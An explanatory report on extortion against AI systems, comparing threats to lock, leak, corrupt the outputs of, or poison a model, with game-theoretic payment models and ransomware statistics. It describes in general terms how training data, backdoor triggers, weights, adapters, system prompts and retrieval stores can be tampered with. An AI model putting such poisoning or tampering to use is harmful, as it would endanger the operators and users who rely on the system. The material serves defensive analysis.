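# Extortion and Ransomware Against AI Systems: Threats to Lock, Leak, Misuse or Poison a Model

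## Ransomware, extortion and the parts of an AI system that can be attacked

Ransomware is malicious software that makes an organisation's files unusable until the organisation pays the attacker. It is the best-known form of computer extortion, in which a criminal gains power over a victim's systems or data and demands money to undo harm or refrain from causing it. Organisations that build or run AI systems can face ransomware too, since a model is a set of files on a server. Unlike most ransomware victims, they also own a system that talks to customers, makes decisions or is supplied to other companies under their name, and an intruder might change how that system behaves. An attacker could demand money not to do so.

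Criminals have already used locking and leaking against AI companies. There is no known public case of anyone demanding a ransom by threatening to make a model misbehave or to release a poisoned one, although researchers have demonstrated many of the technical steps such a threat would require.

### How conventional ransomware works

An attacker first gets into a network by getting somebody to open a malicious attachment, buying a stolen password, or finding an unpatched internet-facing machine. The first machine is rarely worth much, so the attacker spends hours to weeks moving through the network, collecting administrator passwords and looking for the file servers and, above all, the backups. Attackers try to delete or encrypt the backups too, because a victim who can restore from a clean backup does not need a decryption key.

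The malware then encrypts the files, usually by combining two kinds of cipher. A fast cipher scrambles the files with a freshly generated key, which could also unscramble them. The malware then encrypts that key with a slower "public-key" cipher, in which one key locks and a different key unlocks. The malware contains only the locking key, and the attacker keeps the unlocking key, so an analyst who takes the malware apart finds nothing that will open the files. If the attacker has made no mistakes, the victim has no practical way to work out the key.

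A ransom note gives a contact address, a deadline and a price, normally in cryptocurrency. Attackers often decrypt a file or two for free to show they have a working key. If the victim pays, the attacker is supposed to send the key, and the victim begins slowly restoring its machines.

Victims with good backups can restore their files without paying a ransom. From late 2019, ransomware groups, led by one called Maze, got around this by copying files before encrypting them and threatening to publish the copies. This is called double extortion. Some groups now skip the encryption and only steal the files.

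### What an attacker can control in an AI system

The behaviour of a modern AI system depends on several components kept in different places, often behind different passwords. What an attacker can do depends on which of them they control.

Attackers can target a model before it is built by poisoning its training data, which means changing or adding data so that the resulting model behaves as they want. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment on a medical dataset for setting doses of the blood thinner warfarin. With a poisoning rate of 8%, the researchers changed the dose by about 75% for half of the patients. Poisoning does not always require a break-in. Many large datasets circulate as lists of web addresses, without the images or texts themselves. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems that the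 American non-profit still updates, describes how an attacker can buy an expired domain on such a list and replace the original content with poisoned examples.

Poisoning can make a model perform worse on all inputs or only on some. The form that is hardest to notice is the backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, reproduce a well-known example in which a yellow square on a stop sign makes a backdoored vision model classify it as a speed limit sign. Ordinary testing will miss the backdoor unless the tester happens to use the trigger. According to Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control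 of both the training data and the later input. An extortionist who has planted one must therefore still get the trigger into the model's input, which is easy with a public chatbot but much harder with a model inside a hospital's records system.

The weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model behaves, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of them. Someone who can write to the weights file can train the model further on harmful examples, edit the numbers or swap in another model. Someone who can only read the file can still copy it and leak the copy. MITRE notes that an attacker can also test an attack on an offline copy, where the owner is unlikely to notice, and use the attack later. Model files often contain more than weights. Some formats include templates and settings that assemble the text the model receives, and an entry MITRE added in July 2026 covers tampering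 with them. Hidden instructions placed there change the output but not the weights, so a check of the weights alone would miss them.

Adapters are small sets of weights that a company adds to a base model to suit it to a particular job. Because they are small, they take little compute to train and are quick to swap. MITRE lists adding an adapter as one way to remove a model's safety behaviour.

Changing the system prompt requires no machine learning. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the operator gives a deployed model before any user speaks to it, and it may be a few paragraphs in a configuration file. If several AI agents (models that can use software tools and take actions) share that file, one edit affects all of them and remains in place after any one agent stops running.

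Before they answer, many deployed systems also search a retrieval store, which is an index of documents, and add what they find to the model's input. An attacker who gets a document into the index can feed the model false statements or hidden instructions without changing the model itself, and can write the document so that it comes up whenever a user asks a certain question. Here again the attacker may not need to break in, because some of these stores take in emails or support tickets that anyone can send.

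The remaining target is the serving account, the login or key through which a company runs its model on its own machines or a cloud provider's. A thief who steals a key with few privileges can send queries at the owner's expense, and MITRE describes thieves who resell such access. An intruder with an administrator's credentials may be able to replace the model or rewrite its prompt. The intruder may not need the password, because a stolen browser cookie from someone who has already logged in can get past multi-factor authentication.

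A company uses a publishing account to release models and datasets on a public site such as Hugging Face. Anyone who controls the account can release files under the company's name. MITRE has an entry for the "rug pull", in which an attacker publishes a harmless component, waits for people to adopt it and then pushes a malicious update. This works because users check a component most carefully when they first choose it. An attacker who hijacks a publishing account does not have to wait, because the company has already earned its users' trust.

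### Four threats against one company

Suppose Ostrey Health, a fictional company, runs a chatbot that answers patients' questions for clinics. It also gives away a smaller model that summarises doctors' notes. An intruder could make four different demands of the company.

A locking threat is a demand for payment to restore files that the attacker has encrypted or removed. For example, Ostrey's engineers find the chatbot's weights, every checkpoint and the backups encrypted, and a note in which the attacker demands $2 million for the key.

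In a leak threat, an attacker demands payment in exchange for not publishing or selling stolen weights, code or data. Ostrey's files all still work, but the intruder has copied the weights and the patient conversations used in training, and threatens to post both.

An output threat is a threat to make a deployed AI system produce illegal, offensive or dangerous content unless the victim pays. The intruder has an administrator's login to the serving account and emails Ostrey a screenshot of its chatbot recommending a fatal dose of a common painkiller. The intruder threatens to give every patient answers like that one unless Ostrey pays by Friday.

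In a tainted-artefact threat, an intruder demands payment not to release a poisoned model or dataset under the victim's name, or not to reveal that an existing one is poisoned. An artefact here is any file that an AI project produces or relies on. For example, the intruder has Ostrey's publishing account and threatens to upload, as the official update, a doctored version of the note-summariser that leaves out penicillin allergies whenever a certain phrase appears. Or the intruder claims to have poisoned the current version months ago and offers to keep quiet if paid.

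Security specialists usually sort attacks by whether they break confidentiality, integrity or availability. In Siva Kumar and colleagues' definitions for machine learning, confidentiality means that only authorised parties can access the system's components, integrity means that only authorised parties can modify the system, and availability means that authorised parties can access it. A locking threat targets availability, a leak threat targets confidentiality, and double extortion targets both. The output and tainted-artefact threats mainly target integrity. After such an attack, Ostrey still has its chatbot, and its secrets may be safe, but it can't be sure what the chatbot will tell people.

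The fit is not perfect. Someone with an ordinary user's access might get appalling answers out of Ostrey's chatbot through clever wording alone, without modifying anything, and the system's integrity would be intact under that definition. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation by its effect, as interference that forces a system to misperform against its intended objectives, and they add a separate category of "misuse violations" for generative AI. Their version suits the output threat better. The properties also overlap in practice, because a company that takes its chatbot offline to be safe gives up availability by choice. The bargaining differs too, because a key gives a locked-out victim its files back, while an attacker who promises not to misuse access still has that access.

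### AI as victim, as tool and as carrier

News coverage and vendors' reports tend to conflate three things that involve both AI and extortion. One is extortion against an AI system, in which the attacker threatens the system or its files.

Criminals also use AI to extort others. MITRE has entries for attackers who use language models to write phishing messages and generate malicious commands, and who clone voices to impersonate executives. The victim may not own any AI. For example, a hospital that loses its records to malware written with a chatbot's help has suffered a conventional ransomware attack.

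A model file can also carry ordinary malware. Some common formats for saving models, including Python's "pickle", can execute code when a user loads the file. Smith and Ingram report that more than 100 malicious models turned up on Hugging Face in early 2024, and that others using the same weakness were still appearing a year later. The malware can be ransomware. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) cites a case in which the security firm HiddenLayer hid ransomware inside an image-recognition model. Such a model may go on classifying images correctly while the hidden code attacks the computer, and any ransom is for the computer's files. Poisoning, by contrast, corrupts the model's answers and does not harm the computer that loads it.

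A single incident can fall into several categories. For example, an intruder could use malware in a downloaded model to get into Ostrey's network and then encrypt the chatbot's weights. It is then important to specify which part of the incident is being described, because a scanner that finds malicious code in model files does not show whether the weights themselves are poisoned.

### Who has named extortion as a risk to AI systems

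Few writers have discussed extortion against AI systems, and those who have mostly considered locking or leaking. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) briefly discuss coercion and extortion among the kinds of conflict that advanced AI could bring. They suggest that threats might target people directly, for instance by revealing private information extracted by AI surveillance, or might target AI systems that act on people's behalf. Their example of the latter is hacking a system to limit its resources or operational capacity, which is close to a locking threat. They also expect that this form of conflict could become cheaper and more widespread, and perhaps harder to detect, if attackers' abilities grow faster than defenders'. They do not mention threats to corrupt a model's output or to release a tainted model.

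*The Emerging AI Threatscape* (Harvey, 2024), a blog post for the security vendor CyberArk, lists "Ransom" first among five new risks to AI models. It describes a leak threat, in which a group steals a model and threatens to expose what went into its training. The post lists poisoning and tampering as separate risks and does not link either to ransom. It is brief and promotes a product, so it is evidence only that the idea of extortion over a stolen model was in circulation by 2024.

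The academic taxonomies have no entry for extortion. Siva Kumar and colleagues listed eleven kinds of deliberate attack on machine learning in 2019, and none involves a demand. Vassilev and colleagues do not include extortion in their index of attacks either, and they leave attacks on the platforms that host AI systems to conventional cybersecurity taxonomies, so encrypting a model server is outside their scope. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, sort attacks by direction, such as from data to model or from model to data, and their scheme does not cover what the attacker wants. These taxonomies classify methods, and an attacker can use almost any of those methods for extortion, so its absence is not evidence that extortion is unlikely.

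MITRE's catalogue is a fairer test because it records consequences as well as techniques. No technique in the July 2026 version has ransom or extortion in its name. The nearest is "Financial Harm", whose definition includes "pressure to provide financial resources to the adversary". The catalogue does cover the components of all four threats, but under separate headings. It also grades each entry's maturity as feasible, demonstrated or realized, where realized means that attackers have used it in real incidents.

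| Threat | What the attacker must control | Nearest entries in MITRE's catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Locking | Storage that holds the weights and their backups | Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation (realized); Denial of AI Service (demonstrated) |
| Leak | Read access to weights, code or data | AI Intellectual Property Theft (realized) |
| Output | Any one of the weights, an adapter, the system prompt, the retrieval store or the serving account | Modify AI Agent Configuration (demonstrated); RAG Poisoning, meaning tampering with a retrieval store (demonstrated) |
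| Tainted artefact | The publishing account, or the training data or weights before release | Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts (realized) |

A "realized" grade in the bottom row means that attackers have published poisoned artefacts, whether or not any of them first demanded that the victim pay to prevent it.

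## The theory of extortion, and how a threat to a model's behaviour differs from encryption

In an extortion demand, the attacker offers to make a loss less likely in return for money. A company whose files have been encrypted can roughly estimate what that offer is worth, because it knows the value of the files and can test the key. If the attacker instead threatens to make a chatbot give dangerous advice, the company has to guess at almost everything, and paying usually achieves less.

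### When paying is worth the money

A simple model has four numbers besides the demand, D. L is the loss the victim suffers if the attacker carries out the threat, q is the chance that the attacker has the claimed power, p is the chance that the attacker uses it if the victim does not pay, and r is the chance that the attacker uses it after payment.

A victim who refuses expects to lose q × p × L on average. A victim who pays loses D for certain and still expects to lose q × r × L. For a risk-neutral victim, meaning one who cares only about average losses, paying is better when

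D < q(p − r)L

p − r measures how much payment changes the probability that the attacker strikes. If the attacker is as likely to strike after payment as without it, p − r is zero and the payment is worthless, however large L is.

Li and Liao (2021), in *Game Theory of Data-selling Ransomware*, derived a similar condition for attackers who both lock and steal files. In their model, the victim multiplies the value of the locked files by the chance of getting them back, and the damage from a leak by the chance that a paid attacker keeps the data secret. The victim pays if the ransom is no more than the sum of these two amounts. This is the formula above applied to two threats at once, with q and p both set to 1.

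The formula leaves out the costs of paying, such as lawyers' fees and checks against sanctions lists, which should be subtracted from the right-hand side. It also ignores the risk that the attacker could return with a second demand, or that news of a payment could attract other attackers. A company may sensibly pay more than the average justifies if a $5 million loss would bankrupt it. L covers only the victim's own losses, so harm to a patient counts only to the extent that it costs the company money through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. The formula also treats the demand as final, but in the bargaining model in *Ransomware negotiation* (2025), the chance to trade offers changes the best strategy for both sides.

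The people in a real negotiation also don't know the four numbers. In *Understanding Transactional Uncertainty In Ransomware*, Hoevel (2026) studied chats between attackers and victims and found that attackers did not know what the data was worth and victims did not know whether the attackers would extort them again.

### Worked examples

The table applies the formula to Ostrey Health, the fictional company with a chatbot for patients. The numbers are illustrative, and only the $500,000 comes from an outside source, a rebuilding estimate discussed later with the extortion cases.

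| Situation | L | q | p | r | Expected loss if Ostrey refuses | Expected loss remaining after payment | Most that payment is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked model, no backup | $500,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | $500,000 | $50,000 | $450,000 |
| Locked model, good backup | $50,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | $50,000 | $5,000 | $45,000 |
| Output threat | $5 million | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | $1.25 million | $750,000 | $500,000 |
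| Output threat, after Ostrey changes its credentials and restores a clean model | $5 million | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.3 | $125,000 | $75,000 | $50,000 |

In the locking case, paying the ransom removes nine-tenths of the expected loss if the victim has no backup. A backup reduces the value of the key by the same factor as the loss, so a victim with a backup would lose money by paying more than $45,000.

The output threat involves ten times the potential loss of the locking case, yet payment is worth only slightly more. Even if the ransom were one dollar, Ostrey would still face an expected loss of $750,000 after paying. Changing the credentials and restoring a clean model lowers the expected loss from $1.25 million to $125,000 without paying the attacker. Ostrey should therefore be willing to spend up to $1.125 million on that work, more than twice the most it should pay the attacker.

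That result depends on how well the clean-up works. If Ostrey never finds out how the intruder got in, the clean-up might lower q only to 0.3, and paying would still be worth up to $300,000. The gap between p and r matters just as much. If r is 0.45 instead of 0.3, paying in the original output case is worth $125,000.

### Why the attacker's choices differ

In the examples, p is 1 for locking and 0.5 for the output threat because encryption does its damage before the negotiation starts. The files stay locked even if the attacker abandons the attempt, whereas an attacker who abandons an output threat has caused no harm.

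*Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation* (Ryan, Fokker and colleagues, 2021) adapts the economist Reinhard Selten's model of a hostage taker bargaining with a negotiator. In Selten's model, the hostage taker may refrain from killing even if the negotiator offers nothing. Ryan and colleagues thought this wrong for ransomware, where the attacker only has to withhold a key to carry out the threat. In their version, an attacker who demands R and receives a counter-offer C abandons the talks with probability 1 − (C/R)^a, where a measures the attacker's aggression. When a equals 1, an offer of half the demand fails half the time, and an offer of nothing always fails. Attackers turn down money to discourage later victims from making low offers.

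An output threat is closer to Selten's hostage taking. The attacker has to act to carry it out, which may reveal the stolen login, lose the attacker access to it, and attract more police attention. Acting earns the attacker nothing from this victim, and helps only if later victims hear of it and believe the next threat. Some attackers would go ahead out of spite or for publicity, so p isn't zero, but there is no reason to assume it is 1.

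After payment, an attacker who has encrypted files only has to act once, by supplying a working key. This can fail even when the attacker acts in good faith. Ryan and colleagues assume that the attacker always tries to return the data, but that hurried encryption sometimes damages files beyond repair. An attacker who threatens a model's outputs has to refrain from carrying out the threat for as long as the access lasts, so the victim can never consider the bargain complete.

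Dey and Lahiri's online supplement to a later paper on ransom payments draws on an older distinction between extortion and blackmail. In their usage, an extortionist makes a demand and loses the hold over the victim whether the victim accepts or refuses. A blackmailer sells silence but keeps the hold, and so can demand payment again. They class ransomware as extortion. An output threat becomes something like blackmail if the victim pays but leaves the attacker's access open. A victim for whom payment is worth up to $500,000 would gain by meeting one demand of $200,000 but lose by meeting three. An attacker paid to keep quiet about a poisoned model can demand more money for as long as the model remains in use.

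### The four threats compared

| | Locking | Leak | Output | Tainted artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What payment buys | A key | A promise to delete the copies | A promise not to use the access | A promise not to release a poisoned file, or to keep quiet about one |
| Can the victim check delivery? | Yes, by decrypting the files | No | Only by finding and closing the access itself | It can watch its publishing account for new files, but cannot check future silence |
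| What backups do | Remove most of the loss | Nothing | Restore a clean model, which helps if the attacker is also shut out | Supply a replacement if a clean version exists, but do not reach copies that others have downloaded |
| How cheap a bluff is | Expensive, since the victim can see whether its files open | Cheap | Cheap with a screenshot, harder on the live system | Almost free for a claim of past poisoning |
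| Who else is harmed | Users who lose the service | People and companies whose data comes out | Users who act on the answers | Anyone who uses or builds on the file |

Most victims value a decryption key more than an attacker's promise. *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026), by the ransomware response company Coveware, describes encryption as a more effective way of getting paid than data theft and predicts that attackers will return to it. Output and tainted-artefact threats both rest on promises, so by the same reasoning they should be less likely than a locking threat to make a victim pay, unless the potential harm is very large or the victim cannot clean up in time.

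Encryption and poisoning also require different backups. A company whose model has been encrypted can restore any recent copy, but one threatened with poisoning needs a copy from before the poisoning, and may not know when that was. If the attacker altered the training data six months ago, last week's backup also contains the damage.

### The problem of proof

A victim who doubts the attacker's power will pay little, so an attacker who has that power wants to prove it. Attackers who steal data already face this problem, and economists have modelled it.

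*Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) examined 452 ransomware attacks recorded by the Dutch police and an incident response company. In about half of the attacks, the researchers could not establish, even with hindsight, whether the attackers had taken any data. An attacker who has stolen nothing can exploit that uncertainty.

The paper models extortion as a signalling game, in which one player knows something the other does not and can pay to send evidence of it. The attacker tries to steal data, and both sides know the odds of success, but only the attacker learns the result. The attacker then names a ransom and decides whether to send proof, such as a list of stolen files. Proof costs more to produce for an attacker who has stolen nothing and has to fake it. The victim sees the demand and any proof, then pays or refuses.

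The game has five equilibria, or stable outcomes in which neither side gains by changing only its own strategy. In two of them, only real thieves send proof, and the victim pays either every attacker or only those who send it. In a third, both thieves and bluffers send proof, and the victim pays. In the other two, nobody sends proof, and the victim either pays or refuses.

The size of the ransom depends on how far the victim can trust the attacker's proof that data was stolen. Let V be the extra cost of recovering without a key, T the damage from a leak, F the legal and other costs of paying, and q the probability that the attacker stole data. If only real thieves send proof, a thief can demand almost V + T − F and an attacker who took nothing can demand almost V − F. If every attacker sends proof, the victim learns nothing from it, and any attacker can demand almost V + qT − F. Meurs and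 colleagues chose values to resemble their records, with V at 20, T and F at 10, and q at 0.6, which gives ransoms of just under 20, 10 and 16. They concluded that faking proof is cheap enough in practice that all attackers will most likely claim theft, whether or not it happened.

They also found that making proof more expensive to fake can help criminals. In one example, raising the cost of fake proof from 2.5 to 7.5 increases the attacker's average profit from 3.95 to 4.95. Bluffers stop wasting effort on fakes, so the victim believes the real thieves and pays them more.

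Some of this carries over to an output threat. An attacker who has not locked anything has no key to sell, so V is zero. If the victim recognises that the attacker is bluffing, the attacker gets nothing, whereas in the double-extortion model they could still sell the key. An attacker can earn at most qT − F from an unproven threat. Meurs and colleagues in effect set p to 1 and r to 0, since their victim suffers the leak only if it refuses to pay. Replacing T with (p − r)L to allow for less reliable attackers gives the payment formula from earlier, minus the cost of paying.

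An attacker who proves control of a chatbot by making it misbehave may give the victim a way to remove that control, whereas a victim who sees a list of stolen files cannot take them back. A screenshot reveals little about the attacker's method, but it is weak evidence, since anyone can fake one or coax a strange answer out of a chatbot with clever wording. A change that Ostrey's own staff can see on the live system is much better evidence, but it also gives them a time to look up in their logs, a configuration to compare with the approved one, and perhaps a login to cancel. To prove that a backdoor exists, the attacker has to reveal a trigger, and Ostrey can then block that phrase and search its training data for it. There may be other triggers, and the later experiments on detection address how well such searches work.

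Suppose that a live demonstration raises q in the output example from 0.5 to 0.9. Payment is then worth up to $900,000. But if the demonstration helps Ostrey find the attacker's access and q falls to 0.05, payment is worth only $50,000. On average, a demonstration benefits the attacker only if the chance of exposure is below about 47%. This favours attackers whose access the victim can't easily trace or close, and companies that are best at investigating their own systems should expect vaguer threats.

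Proof can also backfire by leading a victim to decide that the stolen data does not matter. Meurs and colleagues describe one victim that reached this conclusion from a list of stolen files and refused to pay. The attackers then published the data. Another victim had backups but paid after seeing such a list, because it included customers' data.

Meurs, Cartwright and Cartwright, in *Double-sided Information Asymmetry in Double Extortion Ransomware*, added the attacker's uncertainty to the model. The victim still does not know whether data was stolen, and the attacker does not know whether the data is sensitive. The attacker must choose between a high ransom that only victims with sensitive data will pay and a lower one that everybody will pay. In their three worked examples, not knowing costs the attacker up to 18%, 20% and 23% of the expected profit, depending on who sends proof. With other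 values the cost can be zero. Meurs et al. advise victims to keep the value of their data private.

An attacker who threatens a chatbot's output probably knows even less about what the victim stands to lose. Company accounts show how much revenue stops when a service goes down, but not what a few hundred dangerous answers would cost. Meurs and colleagues assume that victims know their own losses, although they admit that this can be hard even for stolen data. Their assumption only partly applies here, because the victim may not know what the answers would cost either.

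The warning about costly lies also applies less when the threat is to a chatbot's output. Better monitoring helps a victim of data theft tell thieves from bluffers, and a real thief can then charge more. With a chatbot, the same monitoring helps the victim shut the attacker out.

### Claims that the victim cannot disprove

However, an attacker who claims to have poisoned a company's model may need no proof, because ordinary tests can miss a backdoor and the company cannot show that the claim is false. If customers would leave just on hearing the accusation, the attacker has some power without having touched the model.

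Splitting the loss in two lets the formula cover this case. C is the damage from the accusation alone, and B is the further damage if the accusation is true and the attacker publishes the trigger. Only B depends on whether the attacker poisoned anything, so silence is worth up to (p − r)(C + qB). Posting an accusation is easy, so p should be high. Suppose p is 0.9, r is 0.3, C is $1 million and B is $4 million, and Ostrey puts q, the chance that the claim is true, at only 5%. Silence is then worth up to $720,000. If the accusation did no damage by itself, silence would be worth up to $120,000. A claim without proof can therefore be a serious threat, even to a victim that is 95% sure it is false.

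But Ostrey may have to spend part of C whether or not it pays, because a company that learns its medical software may be poisoned has to investigate. If $800,000 of the $1 million would go on testing and retraining, paying does not save that money, and the value of silence falls to $240,000. Retraining on data that Ostrey can trust would also reduce q.

The damage from an accusation also depends on how common accusations are. Anyone can make one for free, and a company that pays for silence once gives other bluffers a reason to try. If customers hear several such claims a month and none proves true, they will probably stop reacting, but the first few companies accused might still be harmed.

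Asking for a working trigger is an easy test, because a bluffer can't supply one. In versions of the Meurs model where attackers normally send proof, a victim takes missing proof as a sign that the attacker has nothing. That inference is weaker here, because a genuine poisoner also has a reason to keep the trigger secret. Still, an attacker who refuses to show anything is demanding payment on the strength of q alone, which is low for an anonymous email. An unproven claim is most dangerous to a company that has no record of where its training data came from and whose customers cannot check the model themselves.

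### Threats to contaminate food or medicine

Criminals threatened manufacturers in this way long before chatbots existed. Someone who threatens to poison a few jars or bottles makes shoppers suspect the whole product, because they cannot tell which ones are safe. A manufacturer that pays gets only a promise in return, and the people at risk are its customers.

In 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol painkiller capsules that somebody had laced with cyanide. James Lewis wrote to the manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson, demanding $1 million to stop the killings. The company recalled about 31 million bottles across the United States. A jury convicted Lewis of attempted extortion, but prosecutors never charged him with the poisonings, and nobody has been convicted of them.

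The case shows how hard it can be to tell whether the person making a demand is the one who can carry out the threat. After one real contamination, someone who had no part in it can send a threatening letter that the company has to take seriously. Similarly, if an AI company's chatbot had just produced something appalling for ordinary technical reasons, an opportunist could claim to have caused it and demand money to prevent another episode. The company's q would jump even though the opportunist had done nothing to the chatbot.

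The recall also removed the suspect bottles from the shelves. Similarly, a company that runs its own chatbot can take it offline or replace the model, and can do so within minutes, far faster than a drug maker can clear the shelves. Withdrawing a model that the company has given away is harder, because copies may be running on thousands of machines whose owners never registered. There is also no test for an unknown backdoor as dependable as a laboratory test for cyanide in a capsule.

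### What attackers gain by keeping their word

Victims pay more to attackers they trust, so a criminal who plans many attacks has a reason to be honest. Li and Liao compared three types of ransomware to see when that reason is strong enough to keep attackers honest. In their model, one type of attacker only locks files, another also threatens to publish stolen data for free, and a third also sells the data.

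If reputation does not matter, an attacker who has been paid gains nothing by returning the files. Victims expect this, so they refuse to pay. An attacker who only locks files then earns nothing, but one who can sell the data still makes money. Two standard defences, keeping backups and refusing to pay, therefore work less well against attackers who sell data. A backup does not stop the sale, and the attacks could still be profitable even if every victim refused to pay.

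Li and Liao also simulated 30 victims facing a ransom of 50 each, with random values between 0 and 100 for the locked files and for the damage from a leak. When the attackers had a perfect reputation, 15 victims paid to unlock their files, for a profit of 675. When the attackers had also stolen data, 25 paid, and the profit rose to 1,155, including sales of the other victims' data. But attackers sometimes earned more by breaking their promises. When they returned files to half of the payers, profit peaked at about 1,350 if they also sold the data of 40% of those who had paid. Attackers who had no buyer for the data and could only publish it earned the most by always keeping their promise.

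Harmful chatbot answers have no obvious buyer, so a pure output threat is closest to a threat to publish data for free. Li and Liao's reasoning implies that attackers who expect to make such threats repeatedly should keep their word, and that a firm policy of never paying should work better than it does against data sellers, because the attacker has little other income. Both conclusions weaken if the attacker can make money from the access in other ways. An attacker with another buyer has less reason to keep a promise to the victim. Thieves already resell stolen access to AI services, and someone could also sell a backdoor trigger.

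An attacker's reputation also depends on other people knowing whether the attacker kept their word. A ransomware victim knows whether its files came back and can tell its negotiator. But if Ostrey pays and its chatbot gives a dangerous answer three months later, Ostrey may not know whether to blame the attacker, a different intruder or an ordinary fault in the model. An attacker may therefore keep a good reputation after cheating or lose it despite being honest. This makes the r of 0.3 in the worked example hard to improve, even for an attacker who wants to be trusted.

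### Insurance and the size of the demand

*Ransomware Insurance and Strategic Ransom Demand* (Perdikakis, 2026) combines encryption and data theft in a single loss, b, which a firm suffers if it refuses to pay. This loss includes interrupted business, regulators' fines and damage to reputation. The attacker makes one offer, and an uninsured firm accepts any ransom up to b. If the firm refuses and the talks end, the attacker can still make money from the stolen data.

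Insurance against the losses from refusing lowers the most a victim will pay, while insurance that reimburses the ransom raises it. For example, a firm that would lose $1 million by refusing, but is insured for $800,000 of that loss, will pay no more than $200,000. If the policy also reimburses up to $300,000 of any ransom, the limit rises to $500,000.

In the model, the overall effect of insurance depends on whether attackers can read the policy. If they can, insurers offer cover that makes a refusal to pay credible, and ransom demands fall. If they cannot and firms are short of cash, insurance can increase ransom payments and leave firms worse off. Perdikakis finds that capping cover for ransoms can restore the benefit. This matters in practice because some groups search a victim's network for its insurance policy before they set the ransom.

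The lesson about refusal should carry over to output threats. Insurance that pays for a clean model, an investigation and claims by injured users would lower the most a company would pay an attacker. The numbers would not carry over directly, because Perdikakis assumes that attackers keep their word and that payment removes the whole of b. In Ostrey's output example, payment removes only $500,000 of an expected loss of $1.25 million. Perdikakis justifies the assumption by saying that large ransomware groups care about their reputation. But the earlier research Perdikakis cites found that reputation works better with a few well-known gangs than with many newcomers, and no gang is yet known for threatening chatbots.

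### How one victim's payment harms others

A company deciding whether to pay a ransom looks at its own losses, but its payment also funds and encourages attacks on other companies. *"Extortionality" in Ransomware Attacks* (Dey and Lahiri, 2025) named this effect by combining "extortion" with "externality", the economists' word for a cost that falls on outsiders. In the University of Kansas' *Corporate victims of ransomware may make matters worse by paying attackers* (2025), Dey compared it to a paper factory polluting a river at the expense of fishermen downstream.

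An earlier two-firm model, from Dey and Lahiri's *Should We Outlaw Ransomware Payments?* (2021), shows the mechanism most clearly. Each firm risks a breach in every period, and the risk rises with the number of firms that paid a ransom in the previous period. A breached firm either pays the ransom or suffers a larger immediate loss. Each firm considers the extra risk that paying creates for itself but ignores the extra risk to the other firm.

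Suppose that the basic risk of attack is 10%, that each payment adds ten percentage points to it for the next period, and that firms value a dollar next period at 90 cents today. With a ransom of $100,000, both firms refuse if refusal costs less than about $110,000, and both pay if it costs more than about $111,000. Between those figures, one pays and the other refuses. From about $111,000 to about $122,000, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best for itself by paying but both would be better off if neither paid. A ban on payments would help them in that range. Above $122,000, a ban would make them worse off, because the immediate losses outweigh the reduction in future attacks.

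A ban helps over a wider range of refusal costs when each payment has a larger effect on later attacks. If each payment added 20 percentage points instead of 10, a ban would help when refusal cost between about $122,000 and $156,000.

The 2025 paper extends the analysis to many firms and to attackers who adjust their demands. Taxes or subsidies can discourage payment without a complete ban if attackers keep their demands fixed. Attackers who adjust their demands may respond by making victims more willing to pay, and a ban may then be the only measure that works, according to *“Extortionality” in Ransomware Attacks*. The supplement also considers attackers who return to firms that have paid before, a risk that makes firms less willing to pay in the first place. It suggests that a ban could exempt firms with exceptionally high losses.

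The central result carries over to AI systems, since paying in response to an output or tainted-artefact threat would also encourage imitators. It might encourage them more than another ordinary ransom payment would, because criminals already know that companies pay for decryption keys. From the first known payment to keep a chatbot from misbehaving, they would learn that companies pay for that too.

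But Dey and Lahiri add up only the firms' costs, while much of the harm from these threats falls on users. Suppose dangerous answers from Ostrey's chatbot would cost patients $20 million and cost Ostrey $5 million in claims and lost business. Ostrey will weigh only the $5 million when it decides how much to spend on investigating and restoring its model, so it will spend too little for the patients, whether or not it pays the attacker.

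Paying an attacker to stay silent can harm users directly. If the note-summariser really does leave out penicillin allergies, paying to keep this secret protects Ostrey's reputation while doctors go on using the model. A patient with an allergy may then be given penicillin, even if the attacker keeps every promise to Ostrey.

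## What ransom records show about who pays and whether attackers keep their word

There are no records of what victims pay to stop a chatbot from misbehaving or to keep a poisoned model secret. The closest substitute is records of conventional ransomware, especially cases where attackers stole data without encrypting anything, because those victims also get only the attacker's promise in return for paying.

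### How many victims pay, and how much

In the second quarter of 2026, 19% of the cases Coveware handled ended in payment, down from 36% two years earlier, according to *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), a review by Coveware's parent company, Veeam. Among clients who had suffered a theft without encryption, only 15% paid, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). Both rates were record lows. The rate for victims with encrypted files must have been above 19%, since the overall figure includes the thefts. Both published rates rose slightly in the third quarter, but nearly 80% of cases still ended without payment, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026).

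Veeam warns that these cases are not a representative sample, and the bias could go either way. A company that hires a ransom negotiator is probably in more trouble than one that restores its backups on its own, which would push the payment rate up. But Coveware also advises its clients to start by assuming they will not pay, which would push it down.

The security company Sophos reports a much higher figure in *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 organisations attacked in the previous year. Of those whose data the attackers encrypted, 48% paid. This figure leaves out the 41% of attacks that defenders stopped before encryption. If nobody outside the encrypted group paid, about 27% of all the organisations surveyed did.

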